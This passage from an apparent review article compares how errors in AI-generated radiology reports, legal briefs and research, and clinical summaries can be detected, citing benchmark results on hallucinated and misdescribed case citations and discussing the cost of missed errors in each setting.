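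The missing word will barely change a measure of overall similarity. *RadOT-Eval* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead matches findings between two reports and compares details such as whether each finding was present or absent. On 100 pairs of reports, its scores correlated at 0.55 with the number of significant errors, compared with 0.20 for BERTScore, a common similarity measure based on embeddings. The present-or-absent comparison accounts for little of that advantage, since removing it lowered the correlation by only about 0.01. Reversed findings may have been rare in those reports, but they could still be among the most dangerous errors.

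The importance of a negative finding depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. If the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lungs, "no pulmonary embolism" answers the clinical question, and Corbière and colleagues' system grades reversing or omitting it as critical. The system treats a negative finding that answers no clinical question as routine. A checker therefore needs the reason for the scan as well as the two reports.

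### Invented cases and misdescribed cases

Some legal research tools retrieve court decisions before a language model writes an answer. Retrieval makes the model less likely to invent a case, but the model can still misstate what a real case says. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They hallucinated more than 17% of the time, according to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026). Earlier research had found rates of 58% to 82% for general-purpose models on legal questions. All these figures describe products that are more than two years old.

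Magesh and colleagues separated correctness from groundedness, a distinction much like the one between factuality and faithfulness. Suppose a tool correctly says that a landlord has 30 days to return a deposit, but cites a real case about noise complaints. The answer is ungrounded, and a lawyer who repeats it in court will be relying on a case that doesn't support the claim.

Both kinds of citation error occur in real filings. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a plaintiff who cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist. In another lawsuit, an attorney cited the real case *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact words of a defamatory statement, but the court's opinion contains no such rule.

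A database lookup can reveal the first error because it finds no matching case. Someone has to read the opinion to find the second, because *Blackwell v. Eskin* is in the database even if the attorney misdescribes it.

Liu and colleagues tested how well AI agents detect such errors in excerpts from legal briefs and in statements about cases. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The table shows the share of errors that two of the agents found.

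| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| The name and the citation number belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| A word or two of a quotation is wrong | 95% | 72% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83% | 66% |
| The page number is wrong | 53% | 4% |

The near-perfect scores for nonexistent cases reflect the easiest conditions, because the researchers made up those citations using series of law reports that don't exist. The low scores for page numbers partly reflect missing data, since free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. GPT-5 found more errors of every kind than Claude Code, but only 41% of its flags were right, compared with 76% of Claude Code's. These percentages would probably be lower on ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors than the test set.

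As with scholarly references, a failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is invented. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged 11%. The stronger agents looked for other evidence, such as a later court filing that cited the same case.

### How these settings differ from peer review

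| Text | Source to check against | Role of outside knowledge | Possible cost of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The submitted paper | Expected in criticism | An unfair decision on the paper |
| Clinical summary | The patient's chart | Little, except to explain terms | Wrong treatment |
| Radiology report | The scan | Needed to interpret the image | A missed or falsely reported disease |
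| Legal brief | A separate opinion for each cited case | Essential | A lost case or a penalty from the court |

A medical chart is a less complete record than a submitted paper, which contains everything its authors reported. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* checked summaries of newborn intensive care against the whole chart, including test results, medication logs and nursing notes, but even a full chart omits whatever the staff did not record. In radiology, researchers usually compare a generated report with a radiologist's report instead of the scan. Corbière and colleagues count an abnormality as unsupported if the radiologist did not mention it, though they acknowledge that it may be real.

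A summary of a legal deposition resembles a peer review more closely than a legal brief does, because the transcript is the summary's complete source. To check a brief, a reader needs the text of every court opinion it cites, and some opinions are available only from paid services.

A check that flags everything the source doesn't support can also flag helpful explanations. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, an automated check reported hallucinations at a rate of 40.6% in plain-language summaries by human experts and 9.6% in scientific summaries by language models. The researchers suggest that the experts had added explanations for lay readers that were not in the source. The two sets of summaries came from different collections, so the figures don't show that the experts were less accurate. A check has to accept such explanations while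 still flagging invented content, such as a made-up diagnosis.

Medical errors justify more checking than errors in peer review because they are more harmful. If missing a dangerous error is 50 times as bad as a needless look at the chart, a clinician should look whenever a flag has more than a 2% chance of being right. Flags from a detector with 7% precision would therefore be worth following up, provided that clinicians had the time. A patient may not know enough to object to a false summary, whereas researchers can usually answer a false criticism of their paper.

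In court, the opposing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes, but checking takes time that neither they nor the judge chose to spend. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and judges have imposed increasingly severe penalties in response. People without a lawyer are especially exposed, because they may not know that a chatbot can invent a case and often can't afford the databases they would need to check.
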